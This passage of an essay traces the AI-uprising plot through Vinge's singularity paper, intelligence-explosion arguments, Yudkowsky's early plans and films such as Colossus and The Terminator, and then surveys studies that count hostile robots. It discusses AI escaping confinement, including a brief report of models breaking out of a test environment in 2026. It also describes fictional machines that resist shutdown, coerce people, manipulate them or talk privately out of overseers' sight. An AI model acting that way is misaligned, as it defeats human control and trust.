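The wall may also have affected how writers portray superior machines. An author who cannot write such a mind from the inside has to show it through what it does to people, and a mind that readers see only from outside can easily look implacable.

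### The 1993 paper

In March 1993 Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a symposium that a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in Ohio. The text survives in several versions, including one under the title *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993). It gives four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
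- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence do not require anyone to build a separate artificial mind, and in two of them people themselves become superhumanly intelligent. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building an AI from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would be safer too, but was no longer sure. One of his informal reviewers warned that amplification would create a sinister elite, and Vinge suspected that a newly built mind might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of violent competition.

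Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He gave specific years because the science fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous 30 years promising results within 30 years.

Vinge saw no way to prevent the singularity if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings a commercial, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. The obstacle he described was competition among people to build the machine, rather than the power of the machine itself, as in the Implacable Other plot.

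He did not think they could lock it up afterward either. He asked his audience to imagine being held prisoner at home by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that three years of planning would take about a minute and a half of the captors' time. Vinge had "little doubt" that the prisoner would find some helpful-sounding advice that led to freedom. The example shows how large the prisoner's advantage could be, but not that a way out exists. But the models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 had nothing like that advantage in speed, which suggests that real confinement tends to have flaws. Vinge also rejected built-in rules like Asimov's Laws, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and people would prefer the rivals.

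Vinge thought humanity might die out, or that something worse might happen, and asked his readers to consider how people treat animals. Minds about as capable as ours might survive as components of larger ones, some of them only processing signals. In the best case, humans would become their own successors, and those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps given the illusion that they were in charge of "godlike slaves". People could live as long as the universe lasted. Vinge found even this unsettling, because a mind that never grew would repeat itself after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing would have less and less in common with the person who had wanted to live forever.

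He also described a future with no singularity. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate its design, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also the end of progress. In his 2003 annotations to the version of the paper reprinted as *Technological Singularity*, Vinge added what he now considered the strongest objection, that programmers might never learn to organise all that hardware into a mind. He offered a half-serious law in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Under that law, making a computer a thousand times more powerful gives the same modest gain as the previous thousandfold increase.

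The 2003 notes also distinguish a hard takeoff, in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, from a soft one that takes decades or longer. Vinge considered a soft takeoff much safer. His example of a hard one was Greg Bear's 1983 story "Blood Music". The 1993 version also cites the story, and at least ten of the 32 entries in its reference list are works of fiction, two of them Vinge's own. He cited stories mostly to illustrate possibilities and based his argument for the date on hardware. Vinge stated the influence of fiction openly, whereas one has to search for it in Good's work. He treated novelists as the people who had felt the first effects of the singularity.

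### Two years, one year, six months

Vinge told his critics in 1998 that by "singularity" he meant only a place where a simple model fails and people need a more complicated one, and that nothing had to become infinite. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out a different argument, for a singularity in the literal sense. Chalmers calls the result a speed explosion. Yudkowsky gave a very short version of the argument in his 1996 web essay "Staring into the Singularity".

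The argument begins with the observation that computers double in speed about every two years. Now suppose that the researchers who design the computers are themselves AI programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes only one year by the calendar. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

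2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

The sum never passes 4, because each new term covers half the remaining distance to 4. The machines therefore complete an infinite number of doublings within four years. If *t* is the number of years since the start, the speed at the end of each doubling is 4/(4 − *t*) times the original speed. The machines are twice as fast after two years, four times as fast after three, and eight times as fast after three and a half. After ten doublings, they are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half remains. At *t* = 4 the formula divides by zero, as 1/*x* does at *x* = 0. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

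With ordinary exponential growth, speed remains finite at every date. If it doubled every two calendar years, it would be 4 times the original after four years and about a million times the original after forty.

The result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes two years of *subjective* work, meaning time as the programs experience it. Suppose instead that each doubling is twice as hard as the last, so the researchers need two subjective years, then four, then eight. They also think twice as fast each time, so every doubling takes two calendar years and growth is merely exponential. If the work gets harder faster than that, progress slows. The assumption also fails if part of the work cannot speed up. If factories need at least three months to make the chips for each new generation of computers, a hundred doublings take at least 25 years, however fast the designers think.

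People found this weak point almost at once. In November 1996 Hanson suggested, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, that getting smarter might become so difficult that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996) answered with the four-year argument and wrote that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law" (Moore's Law is the regular doubling of computing power). The next day Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why computer power would double every two subjective years. Eugene Leitl (1996) then disputed even the starting point, arguing that hardware progress was uneven and already reaching saturation. Hanson had the better of this exchange, because he had asked whether the task would get harder and Yudkowsky simply assumed that it would not.

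The laws of physics rule out infinite speed. Chalmers accepts this but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a process that stopped at those limits could still far surpass us. The series is best taken as a warning that feedback can make progress very fast, not as a way to calculate a date.

### A hopeful version, some jokes and an institute

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that computing power had been growing exponentially for a century, through several changes of technology, and that its doubling time had shrunk from three years in the early 20th century to one year by the century's end. He expected human-level AI by about 2029 and put the singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Even this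 accelerating curve has a finite value at every date, so his singularity is a time of enormous change rather than a point where the mathematics breaks down.

Kurzweil's version has no Implacable Other, because people merge with their machines and there is nobody left to fight. Even so, a 2011 *New Yorker* article, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, explained Kurzweil's singularity to readers as "the 'Matrix' moment", after the 1999 film in which machines have enslaved humanity.

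Science fiction writers were making fun of the idea well before Kurzweil's book. The dictionary quotes a 1994 magazine piece that treats talk of the singularity as an illness whose sufferers dismiss genetic engineering as obsolete. In the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996), a speaker promises that people will one day control the singularity as they learned to control fire. MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a joke about the Christian belief that the faithful will rise bodily into heaven at the end of the world. The phrase caught on, usually as "the rapture of the nerds".

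Charles Stross wrote both serious and comic stories about the singularity. *Singularity Sky* (2003) opens with telephones falling from the sky onto a backward planet. Anyone who picks one up can have any wish granted in return for a story, and the government falls apart. In *Accelerando* (2005), the intelligences that take over the inner solar system descend partly from automated companies, and their economy is too complicated for humans to take part in. Stross and Cory Doctorow later took the title of their novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) from a joke about the singularity. Its hero is a technophobic Welsh potter on jury service, who must help decide whether inventions from the superhuman minds in space are safe for the people still living on Earth. These writers found another way around the difficulty of showing what a superior mind thinks, which was to write about the nuisance it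 would be to everyone else.

Yudkowsky took the idea entirely seriously, and his debt to Vinge is unusually well documented. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he recalls borrowing Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47 he read that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" and that the world would pass beyond our understanding. He agreed, and his next thought was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He wrote elsewhere that he was 16 when the book changed his life. A few months after reading it, he published "Staring into the Singularity", and within two years he admitted that he had got large parts of the essay wrong.

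This is direct testimony that a science fiction book changed what Yudkowsky did. Fiction led him to the argument, but the sentence that converted him states a forecast, not a plot, and is nearly the same as one in Vinge's *Omni* column.

Yudkowsky later became known for warning that AI could end in catastrophe, but at first he wanted to build a superhuman AI quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institute to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of molecule-sized machines, would first give people weapons that could destroy all life. The institute opened in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At that time Yudkowsky believed that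 superhuman minds would be ethical, although by 1998 he had stopped assuming that this would prevent them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". The institute later began working on how to make such minds safe, and it is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky wrote that some people would object to the singularity on moral principle, and others because they had "learned their reflex reactions from watching Star Trek". He gave no evidence for the Star Trek claim, but it is an early example of an AI builder blaming television for public fear. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, a researcher who began following Yudkowsky's institute in 2006 remembers being embarrassed to mention it, because the word "singularity" in its name set off "insanity alarms" in listeners.

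### Vinge's dates and the record to 2026

Several of the forecasts in this history have already failed. Good guessed 1978, and in 1965 he said that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century, a statement reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Yudkowsky predicted in a 1996 essay that a singularity would happen by 2021. Vinge said in 2003 that he still thought his range of 2005 to 2030 was reasonable, and as of December 2026 it has four years left.

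In 1998 Vinge also said he would bet against the singularity if engineers went on writing software line by line, as a branch of deterministic engineering, but would expect it if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. He thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in biological terms. This was a good prediction, since from about 2012 neural networks that learn from examples displaced hand-written rules in one area of AI after another. Some of the credit belongs to Good, who had bet on neural circuitry in 1965.

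The evaluation organisation METR measures the progress of AI models by their "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour on tasks that mostly involved software. It reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have quickened in 2024.

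Even a seven-month doubling is very fast, and it makes Vinge's range look far more plausible than it did ten years ago. But a model can have a long time horizon without having greater-than-human intelligence. It still fails half the time on jobs of that length, and software is only one of the intellectual activities in Good's definition.

METR's figures don't show a singularity of the kind in Yudkowsky's series either. A constant doubling time, however short, gives exponential growth, but the series requires the doubling time to keep shrinking because machines are doing the research. The quicker pace that METR thought it saw in 2024 would not show that machines were responsible. AI companies were also spending far more on chips and staff, which could shorten the doubling time even if machines did none of the research.

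AI systems have nonetheless begun to do some of the AI research that Good's argument depends on. For an intelligence explosion, their work would have to make each improvement take less time than the last, even if improvements become harder to find. Hanson raised doubts about this in 1996, and measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete does not resolve them.

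## The plot on screen, and how often it is told

While Good and Vinge were working out whether machines could surpass people, film-makers were deciding what that would look like. Most people who know the plot of a machine uprising probably learned it from a screen. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, thinks the computer Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, left an even greater mark on public talk about AI than HAL did. Journalists use "Skynet" in sensational stories as shorthand for the dangers of advanced AI, and in sober ones to mock people who have fallen for science fiction. In both cases, they assume that readers know the story.

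### Colossus

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), adapted from D. F. Jones's 1966 novel, follows the Implacable Other plot almost exactly. Charles Forbin has built a computer to control America's nuclear missiles, on the theory that a machine without fear or temper will never start a war by mistake. He seals it inside a mountain behind a barrier of radiation to keep saboteurs out, so nobody can get in to switch it off.

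Soon after the president presents Colossus to the world, the computer reports that there is another system, a similar Soviet machine called Guardian. The two machines ask to be connected. They start by exchanging multiplication tables, move on within hours to mathematics that no human knows, and settle on a private language.

The American and Soviet leaders get scared and cut the line. Each computer then launches a missile at the other's country, and both refuse to stop the missiles until the line is restored. The leaders give in. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but Guardian doesn't have time to stop the other, which destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

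Colossus demands obedience because Forbin gave it the goal of preventing war, and people who can disobey it might start one. The rest of the film is about failed resistance. Colossus watches Forbin day and night, but he persuades it to allow him four private nights a week with a colleague, who poses as his mistress and carries his messages. Colossus negotiates over this, but not over anything important. Two programmers try to overload the computer, and it has them shot. Technicians use routine servicing as cover to disarm the missiles one by one. Colossus knows about this too, and explodes two missiles in their silos, one in California and one in Ukraine.

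At the end, Colossus promises to eliminate war, famine and disease, and tells Forbin that people will come to love it. Forbin says he never will. Nothing in the film suggests that Colossus is lying, so the ending is closer to Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" than to Ellison's story of a machine that tortures people. But unlike Asimov's machines, Colossus kills people in public to get its way.

### Skynet

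In *The Terminator* (1984), James Cameron tells much the same story, but nearly all of it as background. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains during a car chase that a defence network "got smart" and decided that all people were a threat, not just those on the other side. It responded by starting a nuclear war. The film never shows this war, which takes place between 1984 and 2029.

Instead, the audience watches one robot that Skynet has sent back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to the leader of the human resistance. Neither shotguns nor a police station full of armed officers can stop it. It climbs out of a burning petrol tanker as a bare metal skeleton. Sarah finally crushes it in a factory press, then drives off to prepare for a war she still expects.

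The best-known speech about an enemy that can't be stopped describes a robot that Skynet sends because it has already lost its war against people. Reese says that the resistance had smashed Skynet's defences by 2029, and that killing Sarah in the past was its only remaining option.

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet has a better motive, because it attacks in self-defence. It takes over American strategic defence on 4 August 1997, learns very quickly and becomes self-aware 25 days later. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, so one could argue that they started the conflict. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian reply will kill its enemies at home. Sarah, her son and a reprogrammed Terminator then destroy the research that would have led to Skynet. The film ends with some hope that the war will never happen, but the next sequel, in 2003, removes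 that hope.

Goode finds a common pattern in HAL, Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix*: a machine becomes conscious and rebels by going beyond its programming. Skynet roughly fits this pattern, but Colossus does not, because it carries out its instructions more thoroughly than its makers intended. The difference matters when these films are read as warnings, because the forecasters Eden surveyed mostly fear a machine that pursues its goal too well. Audiences saw such a machine in Colossus in 1970, but they remember the machines that rebel.

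### What the other machines changed

HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is already chatting and playing chess when the audience meets it, so the film has no scene of it waking up. HAL brought the danger inside the crew's own ship, speaking in a calm voice they had come to rely on. The audience also feels some sympathy for HAL, because it says it is afraid while the astronaut disconnects it.

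The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, are a collective of part-machine beings who turn the people they defeat into new members. Nobody on Earth built them, so the story has no reckless inventor to blame.

*The Matrix* (1999) starts long after the machines have won. They farm human beings for energy and keep them docile inside a simulation of the late 20th century, so most people don't know there is anything to resist. But in the trilogy's last film (2003), the hero, Neo, offers to destroy a rogue program that the machines can no longer control, and in return they call off their attack on the last human city.

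Two quieter films leave out the war. Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), falls in love with her lonely owner, outgrows him and leaves with the other AIs. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), wins the sympathy of the young man who has come to test her, uses him to escape from her inventor's house and leaves him locked inside. Goode describes the machines in both films as becoming indifferent to human concerns, which makes them closer to the serious forecasts than Skynet is.

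The Entity, in the *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025, attacks what people know. It forges voices, images and records until its pursuers can trust only old analogue equipment, and governments make things worse because each would rather capture it than destroy it. (The earlier film, according to an aide, added to President Joe Biden's worries about AI.)

### The scene that writers leave out

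Few of these stories show how the machine came to have a mind. The journalist Erik Sofge wrote in Popular Science in 2014 that science fiction writers have "a strange habit of leaving the room" at the moment of the machine's birth. In Vinge's "True Names", the Mailman's origin takes up a few paragraphs of the last scene. In *The Terminator*, Skynet simply "got smart", and the sequel gives the date this happened but doesn't explain how.

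Sofge thinks that when a machine wakes for no visible reason, its arrival looks "predestined", because the only explanation left is that computers keep getting faster. He connects this with a long run of overconfident forecasts by real researchers. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, said in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years away.

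Sofge's observation about the stories holds up, with some exceptions. He says the audience never learns what Colossus and Guardian tell each other, but the film shows their opening exchange of sums, and *Her* spends much of its length on Samantha's growth. His claim about the message is harder to assess, because he offers no evidence that viewers draw the conclusion he describes, and Simon and Minsky made their forecasts well before *The Terminator*.

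Another argument in the essay has not lasted. Sofge quotes the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who said that AI was "not actually trending towards general AI" but only producing better specialised systems. Naam pointed out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do nothing else, and that IBM's quiz-playing Watson couldn't play chess. He said that people fifty years earlier would have expected the first machine that won at chess to write poetry too. His description of AI was fair in 2014, but by 2026 the trend towards general AI was plain, because a single general-purpose model could write poetry, write software and prove theorems.

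Real AI systems also arrived differently from the ones in the films. Their makers trained them on purpose, at great expense, and published charts of their progress. A viewer who took the films literally would have expected a sudden awakening, and might have paid less attention to those charts.

### How the unbeatable enemy loses

The plot needs an opponent that nobody can defeat, but most audiences want somebody to defeat it. If the machine could foresee everything its opponents tried, the story would be too short for a feature film, but an enemy that is easy to beat isn't frightening.

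*Colossus* is unusual in accepting the problem. The failed attempts are the story, and the machine wins. Other films look for a way out:

- They put the machine's weak point within reach. HAL controls the whole ship, but an astronaut can float into the room where its memory is and pull out the modules by hand.
- They let people fight a servant of the machine. Skynet itself barely appears in the first two *Terminator* films, and Sarah never has to outthink it, only to outlast its robots.
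- They make the machine need something. The machines of *The Matrix* need Neo's help, and the Entity needs a safe place to store itself, which gives the heroes a chance to trap it in a portable drive.

Campbell's objection to Vinge, that nobody can write a character much cleverer than the writer, explains part of this. A superhuman mind in a script makes the mistakes its author can think of, and the heroes find them because the author put them there.

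The endings also affect which films count as Implacable Other stories. If only ordinary means must fail, *The Terminator* qualifies, since Sarah needs luck and an industrial press to destroy the machine. If people must fail altogether, it doesn't qualify, and neither do most of the films that made the plot famous. The endings also complicate the claim that cinema has taught the public to fear unstoppable machines, because a few brave people usually stop them in the last ten minutes. A regular viewer might come away too frightened of AI, or might assume that somebody will find a way to stop it.

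### Counting hostile machines

Most robot films probably don't tell this story of betrayal. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) lists 108 well-known robots from 134 films, a few of which are really television series. Of the 59 robots that work as servants or assistants, 49 stay loyal to their owners and ten do not.

The researchers, who build social robots in Tehran, counted any artificial entity that senses and acts using real or invented technology. This includes HAL, who has virtually no body, and excludes Pinocchio, who is animated by magic. They recorded each robot's job, appearance, gender and level of intelligence, and labelled its general behaviour "good", "evil", "both", "neutral" or "a tool". These labels don't distinguish malice from indifference. Disloyalty also isn't the same as an uprising, since a robot can abandon its owner without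 hurting anybody.

Saffari's team chose films mainly for their current popularity. They also required a score above 5 out of 10 on IMDb, an online film database, which is not a demanding standard. About a third of the films came from the latest five years, and fewer than 6% from before 1980. *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper that urges AI researchers to stop making inflated claims, overstates this standard when it describes the sample as the 134 "most highly rated" science fiction films on IMDb. It also credits the survey with showing a common plot in which a superior AI threatens humanity, whereas Saffari's team discussed that conflict as something that happens in some films, such as *2001* and *I, Robot* (2004).

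The list also has some odd gaps. It includes six machines from *Terminator* films but leaves out Colossus. It includes F.R.I.D.A.Y., the hero's helpful assistant in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), but not Ultron, the robot that tries to wipe out humanity. It includes the friendly android Data from *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996) but not the Borg, the subject of the film, partly because the researchers treated cyborgs separately.

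A smaller study, *Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024), found a more even balance. It analysed 34 films and franchises and found robots at two extremes, either remarkably sociable or violent and destructive. The sociable ones were slightly more common. But the study covered social robots, the kind that live and talk with people, so its sample probably includes fewer computers that control missiles than science fiction as a whole.

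Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to group the plots of films about robots and AI. They found 113 such films on IMDb and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. The program, Alceste, cuts a text into short passages and groups those that use similar words. It classified 73% of the passages into six groups, which the researchers then named. The largest, "antagonist", held 27% of the classified text. "Support", in which AI helps people, held 22%.

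The percentages are shares of text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis, and the 27% figure does not mean that 27% of AI films have a hostile machine. The words that mark the "antagonist" group include "door", "truck", "window" and "pistol", which suggests that the program was detecting chases as much as hostility. *RoboCop* (1987), whose cyborg policeman is the hero, falls into this group. *Colossus* is instead in a group called "institution", along with other films whose synopses mention presidents, governments and the Soviets, and *The Matrix* is in a group called "rule". So much of the "support" group is *Star Wars* that "falcon" is one of the words that define it.

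The highest figure for bad behaviour comes from *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), which was designed to test how AI-controlled robots would act in difficult situations, not to survey fiction. Sermanet and colleagues asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, which produced 824 films, television programmes, novels and scientific books. They then had the model recall the important decisions in each work and write some alternatives. People judged which actions were acceptable in a smaller set of 264 answers to 51 questions. The fictional machines' choices matched human values only 21.2% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a present-day language model and 95.8% when it was given a written set of rules to follow.

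So nearly four in five of the fictional decisions were bad. But the team had asked for moments of moral crisis, so a robot that is helpful for most of a film may be in the data because of one dreadful act. The list also includes nonfiction, such as Bostrom's book with the paperclip machine. And the model worked from memory and sometimes made mistakes. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet launches the missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it sees people as a threat. Sermanet and colleagues noticed this error and argued that it did not harm their purpose, since an invented dilemma tests a robot just as well, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what stories contain.

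The hostile share ranges across the studies from about one in six (disloyal servants) to nearly four in five (bad decisions) because the researchers counted different things. None of them used the Implacable Other as a category, so any figure for the share of stories with the full plot is a guess.

Saffari's list allows a rough count. Going by the plots of the films, 15 to 20 of the 108 robots (14% to 19%) are either machines that outthink people and turn on them, or soldiers for such a machine. They include HAL, the six Terminators, VIKI in *I, Robot* and ARIIA, the surveillance computer in *Eagle Eye* (2008). Another reader would classify some of them differently, since it is debatable whether Ava belongs. Only a few remain if people must also fail to stop the machine, such as the implanted chip in *Upgrade* (2018), which permanently takes over its owner's body. The full plot looks uncommon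 in film, although several of the best-known films use it.

### Four hopes and the fears attached to them

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what people imagine about AI into four pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear that goes with it.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
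| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us |

Control determines which side of the pair a story falls on. In *WALL-E* (2008), for instance, machines do everything for the humans, who have become so idle that they can hardly stand. They got the ease they wanted, and the ship's autopilot took over the decisions without anyone attacking them. The Colossus story belongs in the bottom row, since the United States builds a machine to dominate its enemies and ends up ruled by that machine.

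The Implacable Other belongs mainly to that last fear. The scheme doesn't show how many stories are about uprisings, because it lists themes without counting stories, and one story can contain several themes. It is more useful for telling the fears apart. *Her*, for example, is a sad film about alienation, and it would be strange to count it as evidence that cinema is obsessed with killer robots. When Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested the eight ideas on the public in *Scary Robots*, only two of the hopes, ease and longer life, drew more excitement than concern.

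Larger bodies of text support the emphasis on control. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from Britain's national academy of sciences, describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, kept coming up in films about AI. Subtitles can't show who wins, but these cover a much wider range of films than the famous few.

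### Japan, China and the machines that help

According to the same report, people in Britain most often portray an intelligent machine as the Terminator, while people in Japan most often use Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Japanese fiction shows intelligent machines less often as slaves and more often as friends or tools. Astro Boy, the kindly robot child of a manga that began in 1952, is a friend, while Tetsujin-28, a giant robot from 1956, is a tool that obeys whoever holds its remote control.

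Comparing Doraemon with the Terminator exaggerates a real contrast, because Doraemon is a character for children and the Terminator comes from a violent film for adults. They differ in audience as well as country. British and American children have had R2-D2, WALL-E and Baymax, the inflatable nurse in *Big Hero 6* (2014). Japanese readers have also had darker stories. In a late-1960s volume of *Phoenix*, a manga by Astro Boy's creator Osamu Tezuka, the computers that govern rival cities quarrel and start a nuclear war. The Royal Society's project had so far concentrated on English-language stories and was only beginning its work on other countries. Saffari's team called the absence of Japanese animation from their sample a "huge drawback".

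Chinese fiction has changed over time, so any single national label for it is doubtful. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* reports on a 2020 seminar at which the scholar Wu Yan described stories from before the economic reforms of the late 1970s. In those stories, robots and "electronic brains" were obedient servants that also taught people. During a science fiction boom from 1978 to 1983, writers began to ask what moral code such machines should follow. Later writers worried about machines that hide their intentions or rebel.

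The 2019 Chinese blockbuster *The Wandering Earth* has its own HAL. People are steering the whole planet away from a dying sun, and MOSS, the AI that runs their space station, calculates that the rational course is to abandon everyone on Earth, though it bears them no ill will. An astronaut disables it by setting fire to a bottle of smuggled vodka. The 2023 prequel reveals that MOSS helped cause a series of earlier disasters, which makes it look much more like an Implacable Other.

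The writers at the seminar did not agree on what makes their work Chinese. Xia Jia said there is no essential "Chineseness", only the particular experience of China's modernisation. Chen Qiufan admitted that a generation of authors had started by imitating Western ones, and the report stresses how much recent Chinese stories about AI owe to the British series *Black Mirror*. This influence complicates any attempt to treat countries as a natural experiment, with scary stories in one and friendly stories in the other, because stories cross borders. Japanese audiences have seen *The Terminator*, and American children have watched *Astro Boy* since the 1960s.

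Most of the friendly machines on Saffari's list are no threat to anybody's position, because they are no cleverer than the people they work for, or are cleverer only at one or two jobs, as R2-D2 is at opening doors on a space station. Friendly machines that far surpass people are harder to find on screen. The fullest version is in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where vast artificial Minds govern a civilisation kindly and with a sense of humour, but no film has made the Minds as famous as Cameron made Skynet. So although robots in general are mostly loyal in fiction, superintelligent machines could still be mostly dangerous, and a count that groups R2-D2 with Skynet would hide this.

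### What a count of films can measure

All these studies measure what writers and studios put in front of an audience. Even for that purpose, famous films make a poor sample. A film can become famous because it frightened people, and people may remember frightening films longer than pleasant ones. A researcher who starts from well-known films may therefore overestimate how often writers make machines hostile. A low cut-off on IMDb reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a film still has to be popular enough for the researcher to think of it.

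On the other hand, a random sample would give a forgotten film the same weight as *The Matrix*. Suppose studios release 100 films about AI, and ten of them have a hostile machine. If each of the ten draws 10 million viewers and each of the others draws 1 million, hostile machines appear in 10% of the films but in 53% of the viewings. Real audiences may instead favour films without hostile machines. Peiro and colleagues found that the films in their "support" group, with *Star Wars* at its centre, had large budgets and did very well at the box office.

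The Royal Society report calls the Terminator "the image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety, but it gives no figure and lists a study of ten years of media coverage among the research still to do. Such a study would need to examine how journalists use the film as well as count the pictures. Goode's two uses of "Skynet" show that one journalist brings up the film to alarm readers and another to tell them not to be silly, and a simple tally would count both the same way.

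How often a story is told is also a weak guide to how it affects audiences. Saffari's team found that 68 of 74 humanoid film robots could interact with people at an almost human level. They predicted that the public has come to expect the same of real robots, but added that questionnaires would be needed to check this. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research published up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on non-experts is complex and depends heavily on context.

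## Why the plot recurs, and whether that counts against the forecast

Few films follow the whole Implacable Other plot, but writers keep coming back to it. Williamson used it in 1947 and Ellison in 1967, and Hollywood has returned to it regularly since. Critics explain this in several ways, and some argue that if the story comes from old religious fears, or from companies' need for publicity, the forecast that resembles it deserves little belief. But an explanation of why the story recurs may give no reason to doubt the danger.

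### A religious story retold

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued in 2008 that popular books about AI repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt trapped in a wicked world and hoped to live in purified bodies in a new one. Geraci found the same hope in Kurzweil and in the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expect people to leave their bodies behind and live as software. The anthropologist Beth Singler found hope at a transhumanist conference in Britain and despair on an internet forum. She points out that "apocalypse" in its classic sense includes the better world that comes after the disaster.

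Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, matches the two stories in six stages:

| Stage | Religious version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | A corrupt, disappointing world | Imperfect bodies and limited minds |
| Prophecy | A warning of what is coming | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | Famine, war and collapse | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet in a final crisis | A superintelligence with the wrong goals could end humanity |
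| Intervention | A divine figure saves the worthy | A researcher works out how to align the machine |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom on earth | Abundance, and minds that live forever in a digital world |

Thelot also compares the superintelligence to the Antichrist, since both pretend to be good while they gather power. The essay concludes from these similarities that policymakers need not give the warnings much weight, and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears they reveal.

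The match is closest for people who look forward to the singularity. It is weaker for the Implacable Other, because nobody comes to the rescue in *Colossus* or in Ellison's story. To fill all six rows of the table, Thelot combines the promises of optimists with the fears of pessimists. Some people have held both, including the young Yudkowsky, who wanted a superhuman AI to arrive before nanotechnology killed everyone. But Kurzweil mostly supplies the promises and Bostrom the fears.

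The stages are also loose enough to fit dangers that nobody doubts. Thelot's own example of a non-religious rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit planets, and the story's resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't reduce that risk.

Thelot has a better argument in an aside about a Wikipedia page that lists more than 200 predictions of apocalyptic events. The world is still here, so perhaps anyone who predicts its end should expect to be wrong. But nobody could have added a correct prediction of human extinction to the list. Bostrom makes a similar point about planets in *Existential Risks* (2002). Even if life died out early on nearly all of them, every living observer would be on one of the exceptions, so a record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Still, the list shows that many people have been confident about a date for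 bad reasons, and Good's guess of 1978 would fit on it. That is a reason to distrust dates, but it is little evidence about whether a machine more capable than people would be dangerous.

### Slaves, armies and companies

Other critics think the machine stands in for workers. Čapek named his Robots after forced labour and had them issue a manifesto, a few years after the Russian Revolution. On this view, people who live off the work of others have always feared those workers, and a story about robots lets an audience feel that fear without admitting it.

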